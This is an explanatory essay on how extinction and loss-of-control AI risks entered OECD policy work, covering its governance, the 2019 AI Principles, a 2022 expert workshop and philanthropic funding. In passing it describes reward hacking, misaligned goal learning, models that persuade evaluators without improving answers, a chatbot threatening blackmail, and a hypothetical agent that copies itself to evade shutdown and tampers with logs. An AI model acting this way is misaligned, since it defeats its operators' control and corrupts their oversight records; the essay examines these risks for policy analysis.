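# How catastrophic and loss-of-control AI risk entered the work of the OECD

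## How the OECD works and what the risk terms mean

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental organization of 38 countries, founded in 1961 and based in Paris. It works on economic policy, and governments use it to compare experience, collect comparable statistics and agree on common standards in fields such as tax and trade. In May 2019 it adopted the first intergovernmental standard on artificial intelligence, a set of principles for "trustworthy AI". From 2022 its staff and outside experts they convened also took up a different set of concerns, including human extinction, AI systems that escape human control, and competition that pushes developers to neglect safety. How far these ideas spread depended on who may write, approve and publish each kind of document at the OECD.

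OECD work on AI began with a technology foresight forum in 2016, and a conference followed in 2017. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), in its preamble and background notes, makes the case for an economic body to deal with AI. It treats AI as a general-purpose technology that can raise productivity and growth in most sectors but can also disrupt labor markets and competition. It also argues that people and firms adopt a technology only if they trust it, so a government that wants the economic gains has a reason to care whether AI systems deserve trust. The preamble speaks of making trustworthiness "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". This reasoning leaves room for extreme risks but gives them no special place.

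### Who decides, who drafts and who advises

The Council heads the OECD and has one representative from each member country and one from the European Union. The Secretary-General chairs the Council, which decides by consensus, according to *The OECD's Structure*, a page by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. A single government can therefore hold up a text. More than 300 committees and other specialist bodies sit below the Council, along with a permanent staff, the Secretariat, of more than 3,500 people, according to the OECD's *Organisational structure* page. Member countries pay for most of this through assessed and voluntary contributions, under a two-year work program and budget set by the OECD.

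The Digital Policy Committee, called the Committee on Digital Economy Policy until 2024, handles the OECD's work on AI. In 2022 it created the Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO), which deals only with AI. The working party's members are mostly the national officials who run AI policy in their own countries, and the OECD's *About AIGO* page lists foresight among the work they direct. The OECD had earlier used the same acronym for the temporary group of experts that did the preparatory work for the 2019 principles.

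The Secretariat's AI unit is part of the directorate for science, technology and innovation and takes its direction from AIGO. It runs the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, a website that collects data and national AI policies. The Secretariat also has a Strategic Foresight Unit, part of the Secretary-General's office, which studies possible long-term changes of every kind.

Four official bodies represent groups outside government at the OECD. Business at OECD (BIAC) represents companies, the Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC) represents unions, CSISAC represents civil society groups, and ITAC represents the internet's technical community. All four take part in AIGO's meetings and nominate experts, but they do not adopt standards. In the 2018–19 expert group, employees of IBM and Microsoft represented BIAC, and the head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group,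 represented civil society.

Outside experts contribute through an informal network created in 2020. By early 2024 it had over 400 members in six groups, including the Expert Group on AI Futures, which the AI unit and the Strategic Foresight Unit run together. Under the OECD's (2024) terms of reference for the network, the groups are not official bodies, make no official decisions and issue no guidance on the OECD's behalf. Members are unpaid and typically meet online for 90 minutes every six to eight weeks. Each member country may nominate two people to a group. The Secretariat and the co-chairs can invite more, and the Secretariat selects the co-chairs in consultation with governments. The Secretariat then drafts the reports and takes them to AIGO and the Digital Policy Committee.

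A group should aim for full agreement, but a bare majority counts as "rough consensus". If there is no majority, the Secretariat may use the discussion in a report, provided it describes the disagreement neutrally.

This arrangement makes it fairly easy to bring a new idea into OECD discussions but hard to turn it into an OECD standard. Staff can invite a computer scientist who worries about extinction without first persuading every member government, but a standard addressing that worry can be adopted only if no government blocks it.

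### The ranks of OECD documents

A sentence about extinction carries very different weight depending on where it stands. From lowest to highest, the ranks are these:

| Document | Who must approve it | Whom it speaks for |
|---|---|---|
| Unattributed meeting summary | The Secretariat | Nobody by name |
| Signed blog post | Its authors | Its authors |
| Working or policy paper | A committee of governments for a policy paper, not necessarily for a working paper | The Secretariat or the named authors |
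| Text agreed by governments | The governments listed in it | Those governments |
| Recommendation of the Council | The Council, by consensus | The OECD's members, and other countries that adhere |

Meeting summaries come from closed sessions. The OECD's concept note for the Expert Group on AI Futures puts its meetings under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. A typical summary, OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024), covers two sessions held under that rule in September 2023. An earlier example is the notes the OECD (2023) published from a workshop with AI technologists, which the AI unit and the Strategic Foresight Unit convened as part of a project on "Emerging Global Existential Risks". Such summaries are good evidence that somebody raised an idea, but not that anyone else in the room accepted it.

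A blog post has named authors who can be held responsible for its views. When the co-chairs of the futures group announced it on the OECD's AI blog, they wrote that expert opinion on AI's future ranged from a golden age to "an extinction-level risk", and listed "inability to control superhuman intelligence" among the risks under study. According to a disclaimer below the post, these opinions are the authors' alone.

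The status of a paper is harder to judge, because the OECD's series on artificial intelligence includes both policy reports and working papers. The OECD explains the difference in its description of a sister series on the digital economy. A committee officially declassifies policy reports, meaning it releases restricted documents to the public, while occasional working papers are meant to share early knowledge. The label on the cover shows which kind a paper is. OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, the main product of the futures group, is a policy paper. A committee that releases such a paper has agreed to its publication, but this does not bind any government to follow the advice.

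The two top ranks do commit governments, though not in law. Ministers or other high-level representatives can adopt a declaration, which the OECD classes as a "substantive outcome document". It speaks only for the governments listed as adhering to it and usually sets general principles or long-term goals. A Recommendation comes from the Council itself. It is not legally binding, but it is a political commitment, and the countries behind it are expected to do their best to carry it out. (The Council can also adopt Decisions, which do bind members, except those that abstain. The AI standard is not one.)

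The 2019 Recommendation went through several stages before it was adopted. More than 50 experts met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The digital committee turned their output into a draft, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the text at a special meeting in March. Ministers sitting as the Council adopted it on May 22. Even a change to the definition of "AI system" in 2023 had to pass a joint session of the committee and AIGO, and then the Council.

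### The merger with the Global Partnership on AI

More countries have had a say over OECD papers on AI since July 2024, when the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) merged with the OECD's AI work. Canada and France had launched GPAI in 2020 for joint research and pilot projects. It had its own members, including India, and a secretariat housed at the OECD. According to the concept note by GPAI (2024), talks on new hosting terms failed in 2023, and members then had to choose between moving the secretariat elsewhere and merging with the OECD's AI work under the GPAI name. They chose to merge, and ministers announced the result in the New Delhi declaration of GPAI (2024), a text agreed by governments. The merged body began with 44 countries, according to the OECD (2024), and has since grown to 46 and the European Union, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* page.

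All members have equal standing, whether or not they belong to the OECD, and their joint assembly, the Plenary, approves and declassifies papers by consensus. According to the concept note, the Secretariat first drafts an outline with the experts and shows it to a steering group that includes some of the governments, then to the full Plenary. It then writes the full text, taking their comments into account, and submits it to the Plenary for approval. Delegates therefore have several chances to object to a phrase before a paper is published. The Recommendation, however, remains an act of the OECD Council, on which India and Brazil, for example, have no seat.

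### What outsiders can see

AIGO's debates are not public. The OECD's public search covers unclassified and declassified documents, while authorized users can read all official ones. Under a Council resolution, the OECD opens its historical archives after ten years, so papers from the 2023 disputes would become available in 2033 at the earliest. The Secretariat records the expert groups' meetings, but only its staff may use the recordings, and participants may not share documents or disclose what was discussed.

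Governments' opinions occasionally become public. The Austrian chancellery's website hosts a report marked "For Official Use" that the OECD (2024) prepared for ministers on how countries had applied the AI Recommendation. It includes questionnaire results, but only in pooled form. The ranking of risks from advanced AI, with cybersecurity threats and disinformation at the top, is based on seven replies, although 46 countries adhered to the Recommendation at the time. Respondents picked five risks from a preset list. "One Adherent", which the public cannot identify, thought more work might be needed to assess how well the principles deal with frontier systems, meaning the most capable ones.

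Resistance from governments therefore often has to be inferred. If a meeting summary discusses extinction and the text agreed a year later mentions only "undue harm", a delegation may have struck the stronger word. But the Secretariat may never have proposed it, or delegates may have thought the milder phrase covered the case. A signed objection, or a draft that can be compared with the final text, is much better evidence than a missing word.

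### The vocabulary of risk

The disputed terms "catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" refer to harms of different sizes. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or the failure of critical systems. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic from an engineered virus would be catastrophic if it killed fifty million people and the survivors rebuilt, but existential if it left nobody alive or too few people to recover.

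Other terms describe the cause of harm. Misuse means that a person does harm with a system that works as they intend, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write convincing scam letters. In an accident, nobody intends the harm. For example, a medical program might recommend the wrong dose because its information is out of date. Some cases fall between the two, as when an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) reads them and acts against its user. The user sees a malfunction, although the attacker intended the harm.

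Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what people intend or value. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of the science mandated by the governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and its advisory panel includes an OECD nominee. It gives a clear example of misalignment, in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still navigate well, but it had learned the wrong goal. A mismatch can also start with the goal that people set. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, without improving the answers.

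Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A system that copied itself to computers around the world and kept running despite every attempt to shut it down would meet this definition. Loss of control can happen only if a system has the abilities to undermine control, it tends to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has the access to do so. Misalignment makes this more likely but is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary. An early chatbot that threatened to blackmail a user was misaligned, but its developer remained in control of it. Loss of control could also happen without misalignment if someone deliberately instructed a system to escape control. The definition does not cover a slower, "passive" loss, in which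 people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control.

Experts disagree about how likely these risks are. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, compared definitions of "loss of control" from research, law and policy and found that they differ in how bad the outcome must be and whether it must last. The definition in the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. A US Senate bill sets a lower threshold and includes even a system that behaves contrary to its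 instructions.

Stix and colleagues placed twelve scenarios from the literature on a graph of severity against persistence and proposed three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to stop, perhaps requiring great cost. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. They acknowledge that the boundaries are rough, because they used economic damage as a proxy for both severity and persistence. Still, the range is wide enough that two delegates who both accept the words "loss of control" in an OECD paper may mean different things by them, one an expensive software failure and the other human extinction.

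## Trustworthy AI: how the 2019 Principles described risk

The Recommendation of May 2019 uses the phrase "trustworthy AI" throughout but does not define it. It defines "AI system", "AI actors" and three other terms at the start, while "trustworthy" takes its meaning from five principles. A trustworthy system serves inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. It respects human-centered values and fairness, is transparent and explainable, and is robust, secure and safe. The fifth principle, accountability, means that somebody answers for how the system works. The Council addressed these principles mainly to "AI actors", the people and organizations that play an active part in a system's life cycle, including those that deploy or operate it.

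Five recommendations to governments follow: to invest in AI research, foster the data and infrastructure that AI needs, help systems move from the laboratory into use, prepare workers for change, and cooperate internationally. Of the ten items, only principle 1.4 has safety as its main subject.

### Who drafted and adopted the text

Wonki Min, South Korea's vice-minister for science and information technology, chaired both the expert group and the digital committee. The OECD lists expert group members from 23 countries and the European Commission. Most of the national members worked for economic, technology or communications ministries and agencies, and none worked for a defense ministry.

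The invited experts included Verity Harding of DeepMind and Jack Clark of OpenAI. Both organizations openly aimed to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and both employed researchers who studied how such systems might go wrong. Some of the experts had therefore probably encountered the idea of AI escaping control, but the drafting history that the OECD published with the Recommendation does not show whether anyone proposed including it in the Principles.

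The 36 countries then in the OECD adopted the Principles along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* noted that the United States signed but China did not. Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had members in the expert group but were not among the 42 countries.

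### The safety principle, clause by clause

Under the first clause of principle 1.4, AI systems should be robust, secure and safe "throughout their entire lifecycle". They should "function appropriately" and pose no "unreasonable safety risk" in normal use, "foreseeable use or misuse", or "other adverse conditions". Foreseeable misuse might be a driver falling asleep in a car that still needs supervision, which the manufacturer has to plan for even if the manual forbids it. The obvious example of the catch-all "other adverse conditions" is an attack. The OECD's companion book, *Artificial Intelligence in Society* (2019), describes hackers taking control of driverless cars or home appliances and changing their settings remotely.

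The word "unreasonable" implies that some risk is acceptable. The OECD's explanatory page *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* says that consumer protection law and similar rules already identify which safety risks are unreasonable, and that governments must work out how far those rules apply to AI. The standard therefore comes largely from the law on cars, toys and kitchen appliances, which has long been applied to injuries to buyers and bystanders but offers little help in deciding how small a chance of a million deaths would be reasonable.

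Under the second clause, AI actors should be able to trace the datasets, processes and decisions behind a system, so that someone can later analyze its results and respond to inquiries. If a bank's system refuses a loan, the bank should be able to find out which data the system used. The duty extends only as far as is "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of art", so a developer cannot breach it by failing to explain what no current method can explain.

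The third clause calls for "a systematic risk management approach" in every phase of a system's life. The OECD named privacy, digital security, safety and bias as examples of the risks. How much each actor must do depends on its role, the context and its "ability to act". The companion book describes six steps, in which an organization defines what the system is for, identifies the people involved or affected, assesses the effects on them, chooses measures that match the risk, carries them out, and monitors the results.

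Together, the clauses describe a product that may fail or be misused, with an identifiable company behind it. The Recommendation's definitions are consistent with that description. They describe an AI system as working toward "human-defined objectives", so a person sets the goal. Under the definition of the lifecycle, a decision to retire a system may come at any point while it is in operation, and the text does not address a system that stays in operation after that decision.

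The OECD took the same approach in the book's discussion of safety, which is mostly about liability. It covers who should pay for harm, whether they should pay even without fault, what counts as a "defect" in software that keeps learning, and who has to prove it. Autonomy matters mainly because it makes blame harder to assign. A passenger in a driverless car cannot be at fault for a crash. Legal experts cited in the book doubted that a "registered keeper" could be blamed either, because a keeper would have to be able to control the risk.

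### What the principles leave out

The 2019 principles omit four concerns that later became prominent at the OECD: highly capable general systems as a separate class, harm to a whole society from a single system, systems that resist correction, and competition that leads developers to neglect safety. The Recommendation is short, so these omissions alone prove little, but two longer OECD publications show how staff and experts understood it.

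The first is the 2019 book, which the digital committee cleared for publication that April. The OECD limited it to AI "in the present and near term". The second is the *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems*, a guide for sorting AI systems by their policy implications. The same committee approved it before the OECD (2022) published it in February 2022. More than 60 experts worked on the framework, and Jack Clark, by then at the AI developer Anthropic, was one of the three co-chairs. It describes a system along five dimensions: the people it affects, its economic setting, its data, its model, and its task and output.

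Neither publication treats highly capable general systems as a separate source of danger. The book's passage on infrastructure includes an estimate that AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, needed 300,000 times the computing power of the largest experiment six years earlier. The book uses this figure as evidence that AI projects need expensive equipment.

By 2022 the experts were classifying a general system, the language model GPT-3. They acknowledged that developers could in theory use it in any sector, and that a creative-writing tool built on it would need different treatment from one that gave medical advice. They then classified the writing tool, and on that basis rated GPT-3 as narrowly deployed, low in autonomy and unimportant for essential services, although they noted that it could affect elections and freedom of thought.

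The OECD acknowledged this limitation. It had tested a draft of the framework in an online survey in June 2021, in which 151 people each fully classified one of seven sample systems. Their answers agreed more for systems with a specific use, such as credit scoring, than for more general ones, such as a voice assistant. The OECD concluded that the framework was "best suited to specific applications of AI systems rather than to generic AI systems".

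Harm to society as a whole gets somewhat more attention. The Recommendation's preamble mentions effects on inequality and democracy, but attributes them to the spread of AI in general. In the book, the OECD went further and argued that governments should consider the total harm a system does as well as the harm in each case. Its example was a small set of AI tools that many services use to decide on loans, insurance and background checks. One error could then cause a person a series of minor setbacks, and do the same to a great many other people. This argument is about scale, but the large harm is still a sum of small ones. The sample human rights checklist in the 2022 framework includes a line for "aggregate society-level risk", with the instruction "please detail" and no further guidance.

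The framework comes closest to discussing systems that resist correction in a passage on "goal-driven optimisation", the task of finding the best way to reach a set goal. If such systems showed exponential growth, the OECD wrote, "limits on the power of this type of system may be needed", and it gave artificial general intelligence as the example. In the next sentence, it warned that a system with an imperfectly specified goal may drift away from the intended behavior. Both concerns later became part of the debate on misalignment. A committee of governments had approved the document, but the two sentences take up only a few lines in a report of more than 70 pages, and the experts did not include either idea in the criteria.

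One might expect the framework to address loss of control under its autonomy criterion, which has four levels taken from aviation. At the lowest level, a system only advises. At the second it acts if a person agrees, at the third it acts unless a person vetoes, and at the highest it acts without human involvement. AlphaGo Zero was rated "high" for autonomy and received no mark for any effect on human rights or well-being, which is sensible for a program that plays Go. But the scale shows only whether people have a veto, not whether the system would obey it.

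The experts had some contact with people who worried about such risks. The OECD lists the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, among those who sent written comments on the draft in 2021. It also thanks a member of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative in the framework's acknowledgments, which do not connect either organization with any particular sentence.

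The 2019 texts support competition between AI developers. The Recommendation advises governments to adapt their rules to "encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI". In his preface to *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, Angel Gurría, then Secretary-General, listed market concentration among the growing concerns about AI, next to inequality, climate change and the digital divide. An economic organization would naturally worry about having too few competitors. The principles do not mention the possibility that rivalry itself might make AI more dangerous.

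### Two test cases

The principles are best suited to problems like a biased hiring tool. Suppose an employer's software ranks job applicants and has learned from past decisions to rank women lower. The second principle covers non-discrimination. Under the third, a rejected applicant should get a plain account of the factors and logic behind the result, so that she can challenge it. Traceability lets an investigator go back to the training data. Risk management should have caught the problem earlier, since bias is one of the four named risks. The fifth principle makes the employer and the developer accountable, each according to its role.

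The OECD had evidence of a related problem in 2019. The book cites a Carnegie Mellon study in which an online advertisement for higher-paid executive jobs appeared 1,816 times to men and 311 times to women. It also explains that good intentions may not be enough, because definitions of fairness conflict and a system cannot satisfy all of them at once. An employer could ignore gender altogether, for example, or aim for equal results between men and women, and the two policies may select different people. The principles therefore do not settle what a fair tool would do, but they do identify the harm, the person harmed, the records to examine and the company that must put things right.

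Suppose a company gives an AI agent a long computing task. When the operator orders it to stop, the agent copies itself to a rented server and continues the task. With some effort, one could argue that the 2019 text covers this case. An agent that ignores an order to stop is not functioning appropriately, and it may well pose an unreasonable safety risk. The second principle also calls for safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", which one can read as a duty to keep people in charge.

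Each of these readings stretches the text, however. "Human determination" appears in a principle about rights and dignity, where it most naturally means letting a person decide a loan or a prison sentence. Traceability works only if the records are reliable, and an agent that evades shutdown might also tamper with its logs. The duty to manage risk depends on an actor's "ability to act", which the operator has lost. Under the accountability principle, victims can still sue a company. A lawsuit can compensate them and give other companies a reason to be careful, but it cannot stop the agent. With the hiring tool, by contrast, the employer can switch the software off during the investigation.

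### The case for a broad text

The best defense of the 2019 Principles is that they were meant to set a lasting standard rather than to list dangers. The preamble acknowledges that future uses of AI "may be hard to foresee", and the OECD said it wanted a standard "sufficiently flexible to stand the test of time". A list of hazards drawn up in 2019 would soon have been out of date, but a phrase such as "other adverse conditions" can cover problems that nobody in the expert group had imagined. The details could also come later, because the Council instructed the digital committee to write practical guidance and to report within five years on how the Recommendation was working. Broad wording also helped politically, since every government on the Council had to accept it. If the text had included a clause on machines that resist shutdown, finance and technology ministers would have had to take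 a position on a question that divided computer scientists.

This defense convincingly explains how 42 governments reached agreement. The text also lasted reasonably well, since the Council did not revise the principles themselves until May 2024, when it did so partly in response to generative AI. The defense is weaker as an answer to the omissions. Flexible wording permits people to consider an extreme risk but does not prompt them to, so a company could follow principle 1.4 in good faith without ever asking whether its system might resist being switched off. The 2022 framework was a chance to fill in the details, but it did so mostly for particular applications.

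The breadth of the principles helped them gain support beyond the countries that had adopted them. Public Finance Focus' *AI 'must put people first'* (2019) reported in May that they would be on the agenda of the G20 summit in Japan. In June, G20 leaders meeting in Osaka "welcomed" G20 AI Principles drawn from the OECD's text. This was a looser commitment than adhering to the Recommendation, but it brought in China, India and Russia, none of which had signed in Paris.

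## Existential risk: the foresight project of 2022 and its funding

Existential risk entered the OECD's work on AI through the Strategic Foresight Unit, which could study remote possibilities that the 2019 Principles had left out. Duncan Cass-Beggs, who led the unit until 2022, joined the OECD in December 2016 from Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight center. His job was to explore disruptive changes with OECD staff and governments and "to challenge prevailing assumptions", according to the OECD's *Duncan Cass-Beggs* page.

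The unit raised the subject with government officials a year before raising it with AI specialists. In October 2021 it held the annual meeting of the Government Foresight Community, a network of public officials who study possible futures, and called the keynote session "Longtermism as a Global Policy Priority". Longtermism is the view that people in the far future matter and that present policy should take account of them. Mathias Cormann, the Secretary-General, opened the session by speaking in general terms in favor of foresight, and Cass-Beggs moderated. The panel included Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and author of a book on existential risk, and a researcher from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Natalie Cargill, the founder of Longview Philanthropy, also spoke. Longview directs major donors' money toward reducing risks from advanced AI, nuclear weapons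 and biological threats, according to its *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*.

In its report on the meeting, the OECD (2021) wrote that artificial general intelligence and engineered pandemics could "threaten the very future of humanity", and that government foresight staff might help to reduce such risks. Another session covered what foresight should look like in 2035 under nine possible disruptions. In one, progress toward general AI and engineered diseases had put existential threats at the top of the policy agenda.

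A disclaimer at the front of the report says that its contents should not be taken as the position of the OECD or its members. But most of the roughly 200 people who attended the meeting were foresight staff from member governments, according to The Millennium Project's *OECD Government Foresight Community meeting mini report* (2021). The Millennium Project, an international foresight network, had sent a speaker to argue for global governance of artificial general intelligence, and by its own account the idea was "well received".

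### The workshop of October 20, 2022

By the fall of 2022 the foresight unit had a project titled "Anticipating and Managing Emerging Global Existential Risks". The OECD called it a "horizontal" initiative, meaning that several directorates took part. On October 20, six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the foresight unit and the AI unit held a closed workshop under this project. They wanted to ask people who worked on AI about its future and use the answers in the OECD's work on AI policy, global cooperation and emerging risks.

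Eleven outsiders and nine OECD staff attended. Four of the outsiders worked for companies that build advanced AI: Jack Clark of Anthropic, Jade Leung of OpenAI, and Joslyn Barnhart and Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Clark had co-chaired the OECD's work on classifying AI systems. Four more came from organizations concerned with extreme risks: Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Cambridge center, Ben Garfinkel of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The other three were Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington; Conrad Tucker, a professor of mechanical engineering and machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University; and Hamish Hobbs of Longview Philanthropy.

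All eleven worked for American or British organizations. The list includes no government delegates, nobody from a trade union or consumer group, and no researchers known mainly for work on harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination.

Cass-Beggs and Karine Perset, the head of the AI unit, began by describing the OECD's existing projects. The experts then discussed milestones on the way to artificial general intelligence. They expected an important one when developers combined large, adaptable models with reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards and penalties, and let the result act directly on the world, for example through the internet. Such a system could work as an agent for its user, but it might also do things the user did not intend, and the experts saw no robust method for preventing this. They also thought narrow AI systems already had small versions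 of the faults that worried researchers on general AI. One was "reward hacking", in which a system exploits a badly specified reward. For instance, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt might cover its camera.

According to the OECD summary, participants agreed that future AI could produce critical risks, "including potential existential risks", and that governments should pay attention to them. They thought both narrow and general systems could pose such risks. They expected many of the risks to grow steadily as AI became more capable and more widely used, so they considered it crucial to deal with them early.

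This claim is cautious, since the summary gives no probability or date for an existential catastrophe and does not explain how AI might cause one. The experts conceded that there was "very little understanding of how significant AI risks are". Their agreement is weak evidence of opinion in the field, because the OECD described them in a closing note as "focused on the long-term risks from AI systems".

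The dangers that they discussed in detail were more ordinary. They listed seven developments that could lead to wider risks:

- AI in weapons, especially cyberweapons, including the delegation of life-or-death decisions to systems that nobody can properly interpret
- mass persuasion by systems that seem human
- job losses, perhaps among programmers and other well-paid workers before low-paid ones
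- unreliable AI in critical infrastructure such as chemical or nuclear plants
- governments and companies that use AI to profile, manipulate or censor people
- too much trust in AI recommendations
- a decline in the quality of online text, as new systems learn from the output of older ones

Weapons and nuclear plants could obviously cause mass death, but the summary does not make clear how unemployed programmers or bad translation data could endanger humanity. Combining such different risks may have made the subject easier for an economic organization to take up, since a ministry that dismissed extinction as science fiction could still care about jobs and infrastructure.

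The experts mostly proposed that the OECD extend its existing work. They praised its work on measuring computing capacity, classifying AI systems and tracking incidents, and wanted governments to monitor AI progress more closely. They suggested that the OECD develop good practices and standards for safety, deployment and "assurance", meaning evidence that a system will work as intended. They also suggested that it could become an "independent, neutral, apolitical authority" that pooled information and assessed present and future levels of risk. The published ideas do not include a treaty, a licensing system or a pause in development.

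The experts wanted governments to limit the concentration of power in a few AI companies, although more than a third of the experts worked for such companies. They also thought the OECD and other organizations should seek funding for more work on monitoring and measuring AI risk. A philanthropic grant for OECD-related work followed within months, but no public document connects it to this suggestion.

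### The Longview adviser and the Open Philanthropy grant

Hobbs attended as an outsider, but according to Longview Philanthropy's *Hamish Hobbs* page, he was also "embedded within" the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit, where he led a project on how the OECD could help countries manage "long-term, extreme risks". He had been a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute and an adviser to the Australian prime minister and the British government's Office for AI.

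Accounts of his seniority differ. On the OECD's AI website, the profile *Hamish Hobbs* describes him as a Longview employee who "supports" the unit with advice on AI, biotechnology and other subjects. The *Hamish Hobbs* page of GovAI, a British research organization that studies AI governance, describes him as leader of the whole horizontal initiative, which it calls by its later name. Longview and GovAI had some reason to stress his importance, and the OECD had some reason to play it down. Even by the OECD's account, a private philanthropy employed someone who advised a team in the Secretary-General's office on what governments should do about global risks.

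The OECD disclosed the connection by naming Longview as his employer in the workshop's list of participants, in his profile and on a conference page. His profile classes him as a "Business" stakeholder, although Longview is a philanthropic organization. The profile *Uma Kalkar* describes a second Longview adviser who supported the same unit on AI and biotechnology.

The only public dates for the start of Hobbs's work come from *Hamish Hobbs*, a page on The Org, a website that compiles career histories. It lists him as advising the OECD from November 2021 and working there as a consultant from January 2022. If these dates are right, he began a month after Cargill spoke at the foresight meeting and almost a year before the workshop. Such websites contain mistakes, however, and the sequence alone does not show that one event led to the other.

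The funding is better documented. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, recommended a grant of €720,000 (about $770,000) to Longview to support its collaboration with the OECD on "potential policies that could reduce existential risks from artificial intelligence". The grant dates from February 2023.

The workshop took place four months before the grant, so the grant cannot explain why the OECD first took up existential risk unless somebody had promised the money in advance, and there is no evidence of that. The grant did support the work that followed. Who paid for Hobbs's time in 2022 is not public. Longview may have used its general funds, to which Open Philanthropy has also contributed. Open Philanthropy lists two grants to Longview for general support, of about $4 million and $16 million, but the larger dates from October 2024 and cannot have paid for anything in 2022.

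Open Philanthropy did not publish a budget for the €720,000. The money went to Longview, not the OECD, so the OECD probably benefited mainly through the advisers' labor. Since Longview supplied at least two advisers, salaries are the most likely expense. The stated purpose of the funding is narrower than the duties the OECD described for the advisers. Open Philanthropy wanted policies against existential risk from AI, whereas the OECD profiles refer to "emerging global risks" in several fields and do not use the word "existential" for the advisers' work.

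### From "existential risks" to "global transformations"

The OECD later renamed the project "Anticipating and Managing Emerging Global Transformations". It did not announce the change, which happened between March 2023, when it put the workshop summary online under the old name, and November 2024, by which time the new name was on its main website. An OECD description of the project under the new name lists an event of November 9, 2023, so it was probably written around then or later. If it appeared soon after the event, the project was most likely renamed by early 2024.

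The project's description changed along with its title. The renamed project explores "transformative changes", particularly from AI and biotechnology. The new description gives the benefits of these changes as much space as their risks and does not use the word "existential". The OECD still mentions experts' concern about keeping increasingly general AI systems safe and "aligned with human values", but lists it after bias, surveillance, job displacement and other familiar problems. The description also includes practical work, such as a survey of the international institutions that deal with global risks from new technologies.

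The project's products are now "subject to Members' oversight" through the relevant OECD committees. This could be a new constraint, or the OECD could have written down its normal procedure, since committees of governments already approved its policy papers. The workshop summary does not identify who supervised the project in 2022, so the two arrangements cannot be compared.

No public source gives a reason for the new name. Member governments may have disliked the old one, or the Secretariat may have wanted a title that covered benefits. The unit also got a new head, Rafał Kierzenkowski, in January 2023, according to the McGuinness Institute, a New Zealand think tank, but the old name stayed in use for at least two months after he arrived.

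Cass-Beggs continued to work on the subject outside the OECD. In May 2023 he moderated a session on threats to humanity at a Canadian government conference (Policy Horizons Canada, *Existential risks*, 2023). He then ran the Global AI Risks Initiative at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, according to his OECD profile, *Duncan Cass-Beggs*. He also returned to the OECD as an outside member of the Expert Group on AI Futures.

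### Who set the agenda?

One can object that a small, like-minded and privately funded circle chose the questions before governments had a say. Longview's founder spoke at the 2021 session, and her employee then worked in the unit that had organized it. A year later that unit invited a group of people, mostly from AI companies and institutes devoted to extreme risk. They agreed that governments should attend to such risk, and Open Philanthropy, which shared that view, then paid for more work. Each step may have been reasonable, but nobody involved had a strong incentive to ask whether the OECD should work on something else.

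Critics have made similar arguments about the wider movement, rather than about the OECD. The philosopher Alice Crary (2023) describes how closely organizations that promote longtermism are tied to a few rich donors. One was the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose charitable fund had committed $15 million to Longview before FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Nothing suggests that this money paid for the OECD placement. *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by the European campaign group AlgorithmWatch, criticizes the focus on distant AI risks for avoiding "legitimate democratic questions" that technology cannot settle. Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight center, takes the subject seriously, but its *Global Existential Risks* (2023) acknowledges that the debate for policymakers comes down to how to divide limited attention and money among threats that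 differ in likelihood and timing. The participants in the October workshop had no mandate to make that political choice.

Defenders of the OECD can answer that outside contributions are common there. The Ford Foundation gave it $100,000 in 2023 for a survey on private philanthropy, in which a foundation has an obvious interest. Governments also pay for projects they favor. Germany's labor ministry supported the OECD's work on AI and employment, and Britain committed £2 million to its Global Forum on Technology, to which the United States and Spain also contributed, according to IBTimes UK's *OECD Ministerial Council Meeting plans to tackle the world's most pressing challenges*.

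These examples show that earmarked money is normal at the OECD, but they differ from Longview's support. A government that funds a project answers to voters and has a seat on the committees that review the result. Ford paid for a survey, while Longview provided people who helped to shape a program. The placement would look more ordinary if other philanthropies also had advisers in the Secretary-General's office, but none of these examples shows that.

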